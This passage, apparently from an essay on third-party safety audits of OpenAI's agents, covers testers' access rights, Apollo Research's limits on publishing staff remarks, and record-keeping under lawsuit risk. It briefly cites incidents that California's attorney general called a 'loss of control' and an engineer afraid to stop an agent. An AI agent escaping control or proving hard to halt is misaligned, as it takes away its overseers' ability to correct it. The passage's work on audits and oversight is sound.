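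Any outside test should give the testers the right to explain what is missing, which places little burden on the company. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A retailer could similarly send the full evidence file to its finance director and payment provider, and a short summary to anyone who asks.

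Findings from tests of a consequence chain are harder to publish because much of the evidence comes from talking to staff. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that. Under such a rule, an engineer's remark that she would have been afraid to stop the agent might never reach the public, even though it could be the most important finding of the exercise.

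ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The risk of a similar lawsuit may make a company hesitate to keep a signed list of known faults. However, without the list, nobody has a deadline for repairing them, and the company can't show that it tested the system and acted on what it found. Lawyers can help by settling in advance which records the company must keep, since National Law Review warns that preserving evidence may conflict with privacy duties and existing deletion schedules. Records from staging are easier to keep because their customers are invented.
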